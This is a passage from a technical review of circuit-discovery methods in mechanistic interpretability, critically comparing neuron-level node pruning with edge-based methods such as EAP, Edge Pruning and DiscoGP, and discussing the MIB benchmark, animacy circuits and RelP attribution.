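The masks of neurons in a dropped block are also poor evidence of whether those neurons are useful. While the block's mask is zero, its neurons have no effect on the output, so only the sparsity penalty affects their masks, pushing them towards zero. A neuron that would have been useful if the block had been kept can therefore end up with a mask of zero.

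Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid the gap between training and the final circuit by using masks that are always 0 or 1. They apply a step function to each node's parameter and, because a step function has no useful gradient, use the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Louizos and colleagues had rejected this kind of substitution because it gives biased gradients. Gao and colleagues set each removed node to its average activation over the pretraining data, and they train the masks to minimise task loss and circuit size together.

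Gao and colleagues found that their pruning left in a few nodes with a negligible effect on the task, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. Haider and colleagues use different models and gates, but the Hard Concrete gate does not rule out the same problem. Gradient descent does not try every combination of masks, so it can leave a gate open for a neuron the circuit does not need. A closed gate at the end of training is therefore stronger evidence that the circuit can do without a neuron than an open gate is that the neuron matters.

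### The loss, term by term

The revised version of the method trains the masks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_0$$

The faithfulness term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token distribution on the clean prompt and the circuit's. Node pruning can use this measure, unlike plain EAP, because its random gates let in corrupted values, so the circuit's output generally differs from the full model's.

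The task term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is a margin between the circuit's own logits for the right and wrong answers, and it favours circuits that score the right one higher. It does not use the full model's logits, so on its own it could favour a circuit that separated "Mary" from "John" more sharply than the full model does, which would be good for accuracy but bad for faithfulness. The KL term discourages this.

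The sparsity term $\mathcal{L}_0$ is based on the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of each gate's probability of being open. Unlike an actual count, this sum changes smoothly with every $\log\alpha$. A gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ contributes 0.83, and one with $\log\alpha = -3$ contributes 0.19. The penalty depends only on these probabilities, so it does not favour neurons with small activations over neurons with large ones.

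If the penalty were a plain sum over all 55,464 gates, the 12 gates on MLP blocks would barely affect it. Haider and colleagues therefore scale the penalty to between 0 and 1 at each level, then rescale across the levels. If this means averaging the gates at each level and weighting the levels equally, closing one MLP block's gate lowers the penalty as much as closing the gates of 3,072 hidden neurons, which is the number in one block.

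Node pruning drops MLP blocks and Edge Pruning does not, probably in part because node pruning gives MLP blocks their own penalty, which dropping more heads does not lower. In their main text on Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues apply the sparsity penalty only to edges, although their settings for GPT-2 small also list a target of removing about 70% of nodes. Heads make up 144 of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks, so a run could meet that target without dropping any MLP block.

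### Choosing the sparsity coefficient

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much damage to the output is acceptable in return for a smaller circuit. At $\lambda = 0.9$, lowering the sparsity term by 0.01 offsets an increase of up to 0.09 in the other two terms combined. The limit is about 0.023 at $\lambda = 0.7$ and 0.19 at $\lambda = 0.95$. Haider and colleagues use values from 0.7 to 0.95, choosing one for each model and task after a few preliminary runs. The acceptable damage per unit of sparsity varies about eightfold across that range.

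They also varied $\lambda$ systematically. They could raise it to 0.975 in GPT-2 small without a major loss of task performance, but only to about 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. Within each model, the limit was fairly stable across tasks. A researcher moving to a new model would need to tune $\lambda$ again, but might be able to reuse the same value for several tasks.

Edge Pruning gives the user more direct control over the circuit's size. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target $t$ for the share of removed edges and add a penalty based on the distance from the current share $s$:

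$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1 (t-s) + \lambda_2 (t-s)^2$$

Training also adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep the share close to the target, which rises from zero over the first 2,500 steps. Runs tend to finish slightly below the target, so $t$ is sometimes set to an impossible value such as 1.1 to get a very sparse circuit. Node pruning has no such target, so training determines the size of the circuit. Comparing the two methods at exactly the same size would take several runs with different values of $\lambda$.

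### Changes since the first version

The December 2025 version had no margin term, so faithfulness to the full model was all that discouraged removing parts. It also gave the sparsity penalty a separate weight at each level. A user could penalize neurons more heavily than heads, but had to choose several weights that might interact. The revision for ICML 2026 replaced these weights with the single coefficient $\lambda$ and the scaling described above.

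These changes alter what the method optimises, so circuits from the two versions cannot be treated as repeated measurements. For example, if a later circuit has a larger logit difference, the margin term may be the cause.

Haider and colleagues also revised the claim about memory in their abstract. They first wrote that the method needs 5 to 10 times less memory than earlier ones, then changed this to at least 3 times less.

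### Training time and memory

Haider and colleagues use small training sets, with 200 examples for the name task and 150 for gendered pronouns. For the greater-than task, they report 150 examples in one place and 200 in another. They train for 500 passes through the data, in batches of 32, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.03.

The masks have 55,465 trainable parameters and were trained on only 200 prompts, so they could fit quirks of those prompts. Testing on separate prompts, 1,000 for the name and greater-than tasks and 378 for pronouns, partly guards against this. However, the test prompts come from the same families of templates, so they do not show whether the same neurons would be enough for differently worded sentences.

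The reported costs are:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) | Memory relative to node pruning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Node pruning | 350 | 6,270 | 1.0 |
| EAP | 21 | 72,794 | 11.6 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 | 33,354 | 5.3 |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 | 17,633 | 2.8 |

Node pruning is about eight times as fast as Edge Pruning because each step takes about 0.1 seconds instead of about 0.9. It doesn't take fewer steps. With 200 prompts in batches of 32, node pruning's 500 passes through the prompts make about 3,500 steps, while Bhaskar and colleagues use 3,000 steps for Edge Pruning with the same batch size.

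The times for EAP and Edge Pruning match to the second those that Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024 for 200 examples of the name task on one Nvidia H100, so Haider and colleagues may have reused those figures. Haider and colleagues ran their own experiments on an A100, which is older and slower, and used an H100 for baselines that needed more memory. If node pruning's 350 seconds were measured on the A100, the comparison understates how much faster it is.

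Node pruning uses less memory than Edge Pruning because it blends each part's output once and adds it to a single residual stream, whereas Edge Pruning has to store earlier outputs separately. The saving does not come from training fewer masks, since node pruning trains more masks than the component graph has edges. Haider and colleagues say their method avoids storing intermediate activations, but training must still keep some to compute gradients for the masks.

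The comparison with EAP is less informative. Haider and colleagues attribute its high memory use to loading the whole dataset as one batch. But EAP averages its scores over prompts, so smaller batches would give the same averages with much less memory. Bhaskar and colleagues ran EAP on 100,000 examples with a single H100, which they could not have done in one batch if 200 examples take 73 GB. EAP is also by far the fastest method in the table, although its circuits were less faithful than Edge Pruning's on the name task.

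The measured saving over DiscoGP is 2.8×, slightly below the "at least 3×" in the abstract. DiscoGP has an advantage in this comparison because it replaces removed parts with zeros, so it does not need a corrupted run.

Node pruning could probably use less memory. To compute the KL divergence, it loads the model twice, once with masks and once without. The weights in both copies are the same and never change, so a single copy could be run both with and without masks. The second copy takes only about 0.5 GB for GPT-2 small at 32-bit precision, but about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model even at 16-bit precision. Haider and colleagues still ran the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. By comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100s for about 35 hours to run Edge Pruning on the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

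### Finding connections after the neurons

Node masks do not show which of the remaining components exchange information. Haider and colleagues therefore count every possible connection between them when comparing their circuits with those from edge-based methods. This count may be higher than the number of edges the circuit needs, but not lower.

One remedy is to prune edges afterwards, on the smaller graph that node pruning leaves. When Haider and colleagues tried this on the name task, the share of removed edges rose from 93.4% to 97.1%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. On gendered pronouns, the share rose from 95.2% to 98.8% and accuracy by 4.2 points, though the KL divergence got slightly worse. The extra stage increased memory use by 1.3 GB on the name task, and on pronouns it needed less memory than the node-pruning stage. Edge pruning recovers connections between the remaining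 heads and MLP blocks, but not between individual neurons.

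## How many neurons could be removed, and at what cost

On the name task, node pruning removed 27,129 of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons, and it removed a larger share on the pronoun and greater-than tasks. The table compares the resulting circuits, taken from the revised paper by Haider and colleagues, with those they obtained using the three earlier methods. The score is the logit difference for the name and pronoun tasks and the probability difference for the greater-than task.

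| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Neurons removed | Accuracy | Score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | EAP | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | −0.181 | 2.447 |
| | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 3.618 | 0.169 |
| | DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 93.1% | 8.750 | 6.687 |
| | Node pruning | 76.4% | 50% | 73.6% | 95.8% | 5.012 | 0.466 |
| Pronouns | EAP | 26.4% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 2.564 | 0.148 |
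| | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 3.983 | 0.070 |
| | DiscoGP | 13.9% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 5.375 | 5.090 |
| | Node pruning | 77.8% | 75% | 91.1% | 98.4% | 4.735 | 0.337 |
| Greater-than | EAP | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 97.1% | 0.374 | 0.086 |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0.395 | 0.044 |
| | DiscoGP | 70.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 61.5% | 0.018 | 2.812 |
| | Node pruning | 93.8% | 50% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 0.371 | 0.048 |

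Edge Pruning is the most useful comparison, because its circuits do well on all three tasks. Its accuracy differs from node pruning's by at most six prompts in 1,000 on names and at most one or two prompts in 378 on pronouns. These differences are too small to rank the two methods. On greater-than, node pruning is more accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Node pruning reached these accuracies with 9% to 26% of the MLP neurons, while Edge Pruning kept all of them.

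The EAP circuit for names got every prompt wrong, yet its average logit difference was only slightly below zero. All 1,000 scores must therefore have been at or below zero, with most of them close to it. Such uniform scores would be odd for a test set built from 30 different templates, and they may mean something went wrong with this baseline. EAP did much better on the other two tasks, so its failure on names is weak evidence about coarse methods in general.

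DiscoGP was the only baseline to remove any MLP neurons, and it did so only on greater-than. The per-layer counts show that it dropped the last two MLP blocks and kept all 30,720 neurons in the other ten, so no baseline removed neurons from a block it kept. DiscoGP's greater-than circuit performed poorly, with a score of 0.018, so it is weak evidence that the task does not need those two blocks.

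In their own experiments, Yu and colleagues got 100% accuracy on the name task with DiscoGP. They replace removed parts with zeros because a patched activation can still carry information about the original prompt. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in method limits the comparison with their own circuits, which use patching.

### The two headline percentages

In the abstract they submitted to ICML, Haider and colleagues report that, compared with earlier methods, node pruning removed "33.34% more MLPs, and 59.8% more neurons in the least favorable setting". Both figures are differences in percentage points. The first comes from the greater-than task, where node pruning removed 50% of the MLP blocks and DiscoGP removed 16.66%.

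The second figure is for output coordinates on the name task, where node pruning removed 59.9% and DiscoGP removed 0.1%. For hidden neurons, the smallest gap on any task is 73.6 points, so the abstract understates this part of the result. Neither figure covers the attention coordinates, of which DiscoGP removed 79.4% on the name task and node pruning removed 84.6%.

### Neurons lost with their block

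The overall percentages include every neuron in a dropped block. Adding up the per-layer counts from Haider and colleagues separates those neurons from the ones removed inside blocks that stayed:

| Task | MLP blocks removed | Neurons in removed blocks | Neurons removed from retained blocks | Share of retained blocks' neurons removed | Neurons left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | 6 of 12 | 18,432 | 8,697 | 47% | 9,735 |
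| Pronouns | 9 of 12 | 27,648 | 5,925 | 64% | 3,291 |
| Greater-than | 6 of 12 | 18,432 | 15,066 | 82% | 3,366 |

Only the neurons removed from retained blocks are a matter of granularity. The others were in blocks removed whole, which shows that methods that prune connections can keep entire blocks the task doesn't need. That is a weakness of those methods, but a method with masks only on heads and blocks could have dropped the same blocks.

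The distinction between neurons removed with their whole block and neurons removed from blocks that stayed matters most for pronouns. That task has the highest overall share of neurons removed of the three, at 91.1%, but 82% of those neurons were removed along with their blocks. On greater-than, the overall share is almost the same, but 45% of the removed neurons came from blocks that stayed. Greater-than is therefore the best evidence that an important block can consist mostly of neurons the task doesn't need.

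In Haider and colleagues' tables, node pruning kept six of the twelve MLP blocks for both the name task and the greater-than task. This doesn't support the claim in their introduction that most MLP blocks are essential for the name task, while most can be removed for greater-than. The tasks differ inside the blocks, where the name circuit has almost three times as many neurons as the greater-than circuit. A method that could only keep or remove whole blocks would have missed this difference, even if it had kept exactly the right ones.

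### Where the remaining neurons are

The MLP block in layer 0, the first of 12 layers, is the only one that all three circuits keep. It also has the most neurons of any block in each circuit, with 2,120 for names, 1,682 for pronouns and 895 for greater-than.

The name circuit keeps five other MLP blocks, in layers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 11. Four of these layers have no attention heads left. The pronoun circuit, by contrast, has heads in ten layers but MLP blocks in only three. The greater-than circuit has just nine heads and is empty from layer 2 to layer 5. Most of its remaining computation is in the first two layers and the last four.

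The greater-than circuit keeps the MLP block in layer 10. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had patched the neurons in this block one at a time and found most of them unimportant. Node pruning removed 2,453 of the block's 3,072 neurons at once, along with tens of thousands elsewhere, and the circuit still got 99.2% of prompts right. The many weak effects evidently did not add up to a large one on this task.

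Inside the retained blocks, hidden neurons were easier to remove than output coordinates:

| Task | Hidden neurons removed | Output coordinates removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Names | 47% | 20% |
| Pronouns | 64% | 45% |
| Greater-than | 82% | 67% |

Haider and colleagues describe this as a difference between keys and values, terms they borrow from Geva and colleagues. This is misleading, because removing a hidden neuron removes both its key and its value. The comparison shows that these blocks could lose many neurons more easily than they could stop writing to many coordinates of the residual stream.

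### Accuracy and likeness to the full model

According to the ICML abstract, the neurons can be removed "with negligible impact on task performance", and the accuracies support this. But node pruning has a higher KL divergence than Edge Pruning on all three tasks, and a higher one than EAP on the pronoun task.

Exponentiating the KL divergence turns it into a ratio of probabilities. On the names task, where the divergence is 0.466, the node-pruning circuit gives tokens about 1.6 times less probability than the full model does, as a geometric average weighted by the full model's probabilities. For Edge Pruning the factor is about 1.2. On greater-than, the two methods are almost equal, at 1.05 and 1.04. The divergence from the full model therefore varies a lot by task, and greater-than is the only one of the three where node pruning came close to Edge Pruning on this measure.

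Pruning also raised the logit difference on the name task, from 3.2 in the full model to 5.0 in the node-pruned circuit, according to the December 2025 version of the paper. The right name is therefore about 150 times as probable as the wrong one in the circuit, compared with about 25 times in the full model. This makes the circuit a less accurate description of the model than Edge Pruning's circuit, which has a logit difference of 3.6, although a higher logit difference is usually treated as better.

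The margin term in the training loss is a likely reason. Removing the attention heads that work against the right name could also have widened the gap.

The larger logit difference between the names can explain only a small part of the KL divergence. Suppose that on one prompt the full model assigns 49% to the right name, 2% to the wrong name and 49% to all other tokens, which is a logit difference of 3.2. If the circuit only moved probability from the wrong name to the right one until the difference was 5.0, the KL divergence would be about 0.02. Most of the reported 0.466 must come from changes in the two names' combined probability or in how the circuit distributes probability among the other tokens.

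Whether such changes matter depends on what a circuit is for. Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit need only keep the behaviour under study, and that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary unfairly penalises it for changes in unrelated behaviour. They measure divergence over only the possible answers, and DiscoGP scored 0.020 on the name task. Haider and colleagues ran DiscoGP themselves and measured a divergence of 6.687 over the whole vocabulary. DiscoGP's loss does not train it to reproduce the rest of the distribution.

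The same defence doesn't work for node pruning, because Haider and colleagues train their masks on the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and call it faithfulness. By that standard, the name circuit has lost some faithfulness, though it is unclear how much of the loss comes from removing neurons. Edge Pruning has an advantage on this measure because Bhaskar and colleagues train it to minimise only the KL divergence and the circuit's size. It also kept 82 attention heads on the name task, while node pruning kept 34.

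### How much the figures vary between runs

The table of results has one circuit for each method and task. For the experiment in which Haider and colleagues pruned edges afterwards, they report a second pair of node-pruned circuits, and these show how much the figures can move:

| Task | Circuit | Edges removed | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | Main comparison | 93.7% | 95.8% | 5.012 | 0.466 |
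| | Second circuit | 93.4% | 98.4% | 7.920 | 0.644 |
| Pronouns | Main comparison | 94.7% | 98.4% | 4.735 | 0.337 |
| | Second circuit | 95.2% | 93.4% | 3.000 | 0.351 |

Circuits with about the same number of edges can differ by five percentage points in accuracy on the same task. If both circuits used the same settings, a gap of one or two points between methods means little. The second name circuit is also more accurate than the first but less like the full model.

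Results were steadier on Llama 3.2 1B. Haider and colleagues trained the masks for the name task from five random starting points and got similar scores, mostly the same attention heads and similar neuron counts in each layer, though the specific neurons that survived may have differed between runs.

### What a zero for the edge methods means

EAP and Edge Pruning have zeros in the table because Haider and colleagues counted every neuron in a connected block as kept. Neither method had tested the neurons, so the ICML wording that coarse methods "deemed" them important is an overstatement. The revised paper more accurately calls them "retained".

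The rule for comparing edges favours the earlier methods instead, because it counts every possible connection between the components that node pruning kept:

| Task | EAP | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP | Node pruning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | 96.7% | 94.8% | 98.5% | 93.7% |
| Pronouns | 93.7% | 98.9% | 95.8% | 94.7% |
| Greater-than | 96.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Even by that count, node pruning removed the most edges on the greater-than task. On the names task it removed the fewest, leaving about 2,000 of 32,491. A circuit can thus have far fewer neurons than another but more edges, so the names circuit is "more compact" only in neurons.

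A more serious difficulty is that Haider and colleagues searched the full model again with a different method, instead of removing neurons from a circuit found by a coarse method. The new circuit works without most of the neurons in the old one, but the old one may still depend on them.

The two methods seem to have found different circuits for pronouns. Node pruning kept more heads than Edge Pruning in layers 0, 4, 5, 7 and 11, so the comparison counts at least seven of its heads as absent from the Edge Pruning circuit. The per-layer table for Edge Pruning lists 36 heads on this task and the summary implies 40, but four more heads could not account for all seven. For names, node pruning never kept more heads in a layer than Edge Pruning did, so its heads could be a subset of Edge Pruning's.

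The direct experiment would fix Edge Pruning's edges, train masks only on the neurons inside its MLP blocks, and compare the KL divergence before and after. This would separate the effect of granularity from the effects of the choice of heads, blocks and training loss, which also changed here.

### Larger models

Haider and colleagues also pruned GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and two Llama models with 16 and 32 layers. The figures below again come from adding up their per-layer counts:

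| Model | Task | MLP blocks kept | Neurons removed overall | Neurons removed inside retained blocks | Neurons left |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | Names | 34 of 48 | 73% | 62% | 83,706 |
| | Pronouns | 21 of 48 | 93% | 85% | 20,213 |
| | Greater-than | 24 of 48 | 76% | 52% | 73,189 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Names | 12 of 16 | 82% | 76% | 23,193 |
| | Pronouns | 10 of 16 | 81% | 69% | 25,320 |
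| Llama 3.1 8B | Names | 23 of 32 | 80% | 72% | 93,803 |
| | Pronouns | 19 of 32 | 81% | 68% | 87,728 |

In every case, more than half of the neurons inside the retained blocks could be removed, so the result is not limited to GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 XL, the circuits were correct on 97.5% of name prompts, 98.0% of pronoun prompts and 95.0% of greater-than prompts. Haider and colleagues say the Llama circuits also stay close to the full models. They give no results from earlier methods on any of these models, citing cost in the case of Llama, so the circuits can't be compared directly with what a coarse method would have kept.

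The contrast between tasks in GPT-2 small does not carry over to GPT-2 XL. The blocks retained for greater-than kept the smallest share of their contents in the small model, but they keep the largest share in XL. Haider and colleagues call greater-than the most extreme case of pruning in the larger model. This is true of attention, where only four of 48 blocks remain, but each of those four keeps all 25 of its heads, and the retained MLP blocks keep nearly half their neurons.

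This circuit is also very close to the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.0047, about a tenth of the divergence for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The sparsity penalty may have been too weak in this run to remove everything that could be removed. Haider and colleagues chose the sparsity coefficient separately for each model and task, so a larger circuit may reflect a weaker penalty rather than a more demanding task.

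The paper finds that in the Llama models, more whole blocks and attention heads can be removed for the pronoun task than for the name task. But the share of neurons removed is about 80% for both tasks in both models.

The share of neurons removed barely changes with model size, so larger models have more neurons left. For the same task, the name circuit has 23,193 neurons in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 93,803 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Haider and colleagues take the larger model's high sparsity as a sign that scale adds redundancy instead of requiring denser circuits. But if most of the extra neurons were redundant for this task, one would expect a much higher share of them to be removed.

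The training loss may partly explain this. If the scaled penalty is an average over all neurons, closing one neuron's gate lowers it about a twelfth as much in Llama 3.1 8B as in GPT-2 small. Training is then more likely to keep a neuron that has only a tiny effect on the output. If so, the larger circuits contain many neurons that barely affect the output, and the percentages removed underestimate how many could be removed.

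### The neurons that stayed

Two tests would show whether the retained neurons matter, and Haider and colleagues report neither. The first is to remove the circuit from an otherwise intact model. When Yu and colleagues did this with DiscoGP's circuit for the name task, accuracy fell to 49.2%, about the same as guessing between two names. They had trained the masks partly to cause this drop. Node pruning's loss has no term for that, so the rest of the model might still be able to do the task after its circuits are removed.

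The second test compares the circuit with random ones. An experimenter would keep the same heads and blocks, choose the same number of neurons in each block at random, and measure accuracy and KL divergence again. If the random circuits did as well, the task would not need all the neurons in those blocks, but the masks would not have identified which ones it uses.

A random choice of neurons might also work for the name task. Choosing 53% of a block's neurons at random would restore, on average, 53% of the difference between the block's corrupted and clean outputs, which might be enough to put the right name ahead. The retained blocks in the name circuit also kept similar shares of their neurons, between 47% and 52% in every block except the first. On greater-than, the masks kept only 18% of the neurons in the retained blocks, so a random choice would restore much less of the difference and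 be less likely to work.

For each attention head that remained in the Llama 3.2 1B circuit, Haider and colleagues measured which name the head attends to and how much its output raises or lowers each name's logit. Some late heads copy the right name and others suppress the repeated one, much as Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. These results are reasonable evidence that the masks selected relevant heads. Haider and colleagues did no comparable analysis of the circuit's 23,193 neurons.

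## Attribution to components and to neurons compared

Attribution scores for components have done well in most published tests. Scores for neurons have done well in some and badly in others, depending largely on which units the researchers call neurons and how they compute the score.

### A benchmark for component scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit methods on four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The name is short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and measured the faithfulness $f$ of each one, where 1 matches the full model's logit difference and 0 matches a model with every component patched. They then summarised each method with two numbers:

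$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that favour the right answer, and it can exceed 1 if they favour it more strongly than the full model does. CMD, the circuit-model distance, counts any departure from the full model as an error, so 0 is best.

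Both numbers depend mostly on large circuits. Mueller and colleagues estimate the areas by joining the ten measured points with straight lines. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include every edge gets a CMD of 0.75, and 0.60 of that comes from two circuits, those with 20% and 50% of the edges. A low CMD is therefore not good evidence that a very small circuit works.

The table gives some of the CMD scores. EAP and EAP-IG score edges between components, and the methods in the last two rows use the same two kinds of gradient to score neurons.

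| Scores | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science, Gemma 2 2B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Neurons, single gradient | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
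| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The coarse scores' clear lead here reflects the difference between edges and nodes more than a difference in granularity. The coarse methods select edges, the neuron methods select nodes, and the benchmark's measure of circuit size favours edges. Keeping a neuron counts as keeping a fraction of every edge that leaves its component. In GPT-2 small, the MLP block in the sixth layer has 223 outgoing edges. If only 10 of the components that read from it matter for a task, an edge method can keep just those 10 edges. With a neuron method, each neuron kept counts towards all 223 edges, so the method can match a size of 10 edges only by keeping about 34 of the block's 768 output coordinates. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor node results to this way of counting.

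The neurons in these rows are also output coordinates, not hidden units. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for one dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a non-linear function acts on it. They did not score whole components as nodes, because one component can exceed the edge limit of the smallest circuits. The table therefore has no coarse node method to compare with the fine ones.

The neuron scores did better on CPR. For Llama 3.1 8B on the colour questions, the integrated-gradient version scored 1.87, against 1.05 for EAP-IG. A CPR of 1.87 means that the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, as Haider and colleagues' name circuit also does. The integrated-gradient version's CMD on the same task was 0.33, more than twice that of EAP-IG, so its higher CPR does not mean that its circuits described the model better.

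Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to carry out a known circuit for the name task, so they could check scores against the right answer. They measured how often an edge in the known circuit scores higher than an edge outside it. The best method, a version of EAP-IG that blends activations inside the model, ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time, and EAP did so 73% of the time. Exact patching of each edge was correct 28% of the time, worse than the 44% for random scores. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain its low score. Exact patching also tests edges one at a time, so it misses how they act together.

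### Better edge scores in the 2025 shared task

A competition built on the benchmark improved these results a little. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit-finding entries from three teams. All three scored edges or whole paths from input to output, and none scored neurons.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three versions of EAP with the results of Edge Pruning, which they had started from EAP-IG's scores. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG on the same private test prompts. CMD was 0.03 for both, so the combination favoured the right answer more strongly but did not match the full model more closely.

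Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and found that some edges helped the right answer in one sample and hurt it in another, so sampling noise affects component scores too. They dropped those edges and also changed how they chose among the rest. Their CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of the nine combinations of model and task they entered. On the ninth, the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. The entry combined three changes, so we can't tell from these figures how much the filter helped.

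### A circuit for living and non-living things

Benchmark tasks have templates and usually a single right answer. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested edge scores on a vaguer distinction, the one between people and things. After "The victim was examined by the", a person should come next, and after "The victim was blinded by the", a thing is more likely. They measured the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

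They ran EAP-IG on 500 pairs of prompts for each of four models, using only pairs on which the model showed the right preference. This excluded slightly more than half of the pairs. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges to reach a faithfulness of 85%, while GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%. Random circuits of the same size recovered almost nothing, with a faithfulness 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Removing random edges did much less damage than removing the edges EAP-IG ranked highest.

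The scores were also stable when Punzo and colleagues repeated the search on three different samples of prompts. Any two of the resulting circuits shared 80% to 100% of their combined edges. This is good evidence that EAP-IG found edges the models use for this task, although the circuits transferred only partly to related tests of the same distinction.

Punzo and colleagues found the highest scores in MLP blocks in all four models, particularly in the first layer's block. That block is also the only MLP block that appears in all three of Haider and colleagues' GPT-2 small circuits. Punzo and colleagues did not score the neurons inside that block.

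### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues scored neurons directly, on prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" should get a higher logit than "has". They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. In one test they kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the other MLP activations to their averages. In the other they set the highest-scoring neurons to their averages and kept the rest.

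About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the circuit contains at most that many of the model's 458,752 neurons. Their evidence is stronger than what Haider and colleagues have for their neurons, since Haider and colleagues ran only the first kind of test.

Haider and colleagues' name circuit for the same model has 93,803 neurons. The two counts come from different tasks and different tests. Arora and colleagues ablated only MLP activations, replacing those of removed neurons with averages, and left the attention heads working normally. Even so, the larger circuit has more than 400 times as many neurons, which suggests that many of them do very little, as expected given the weak penalty on each neuron in large models.

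The hundredfold advantage of hidden units over output coordinates that Arora and colleagues measured with integrated gradients also appeared in Gemma 2 2B. To find out why, they examined the distribution of scores and found that hidden units' scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few units could account for most of the effect. The highest-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden units were spread through the model. The benchmark's neuron scores are for output coordinates, so they probably understate how well hidden units would do.

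Some of the neurons in these circuits can also be interpreted linguistically. In a circuit of 500 nodes, middle-layer neurons at the subject noun tended to respond to whether nouns are singular or plural, and late neurons at the last word tended to respond to the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Most neurons are harder to describe, and the automatic descriptions that Arora and colleagues started from are often vague.

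The connections between the neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. A list of the neurons involved in a behaviour can be short even when a diagram of their connections would be too large to read.

### RelP

Arora and colleagues got their 200-neuron result with RelP, a method that other researchers developed at about the same time. RelP needs one backward pass for each score, whereas integrated gradients needed 10 and gave somewhat larger circuits.

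RelP uses the ordinary formula for an attribution score but changes the slope:

$$\text{RelP}(h) = (h - h')\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts. The slope comes from a simplified copy of the model, in which the non-linear operations behave like multiplication by a constant. The copy has the same activations and the same output as the real model on the prompt in question, and only the gradients differ. Its rules for Llama models are:

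- The normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size. RelP treats that size as a constant.
- RelP treats an attention head's weights as constants.
- The non-linear function in an MLP neuron is $g \cdot \sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. RelP treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant.

The third rule solves a problem with ordinary gradients. When $g$ is about −1.28, the function reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient would assign zero attribution to anything that influenced $g$, even though the function's output is not zero. RelP instead uses the constant $\sigma(-1.28) \approx 0.22$ as the slope, and $-1.28 \times 0.22$ recovers the full output of −0.28.

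Llama models need one more rule because each of their MLP neurons multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. Suppose these are 2 and 3, so that the activation is 6. Multiplying each quantity by its slope gives 6 ($2 \times 3$ and $3 \times 2$), so the credit passed back to the input is 12, twice the activation. RelP halves the gradients at this step, which brings the total back to 6. Without this rule, the credit along a path would double at every MLP block it passed through.

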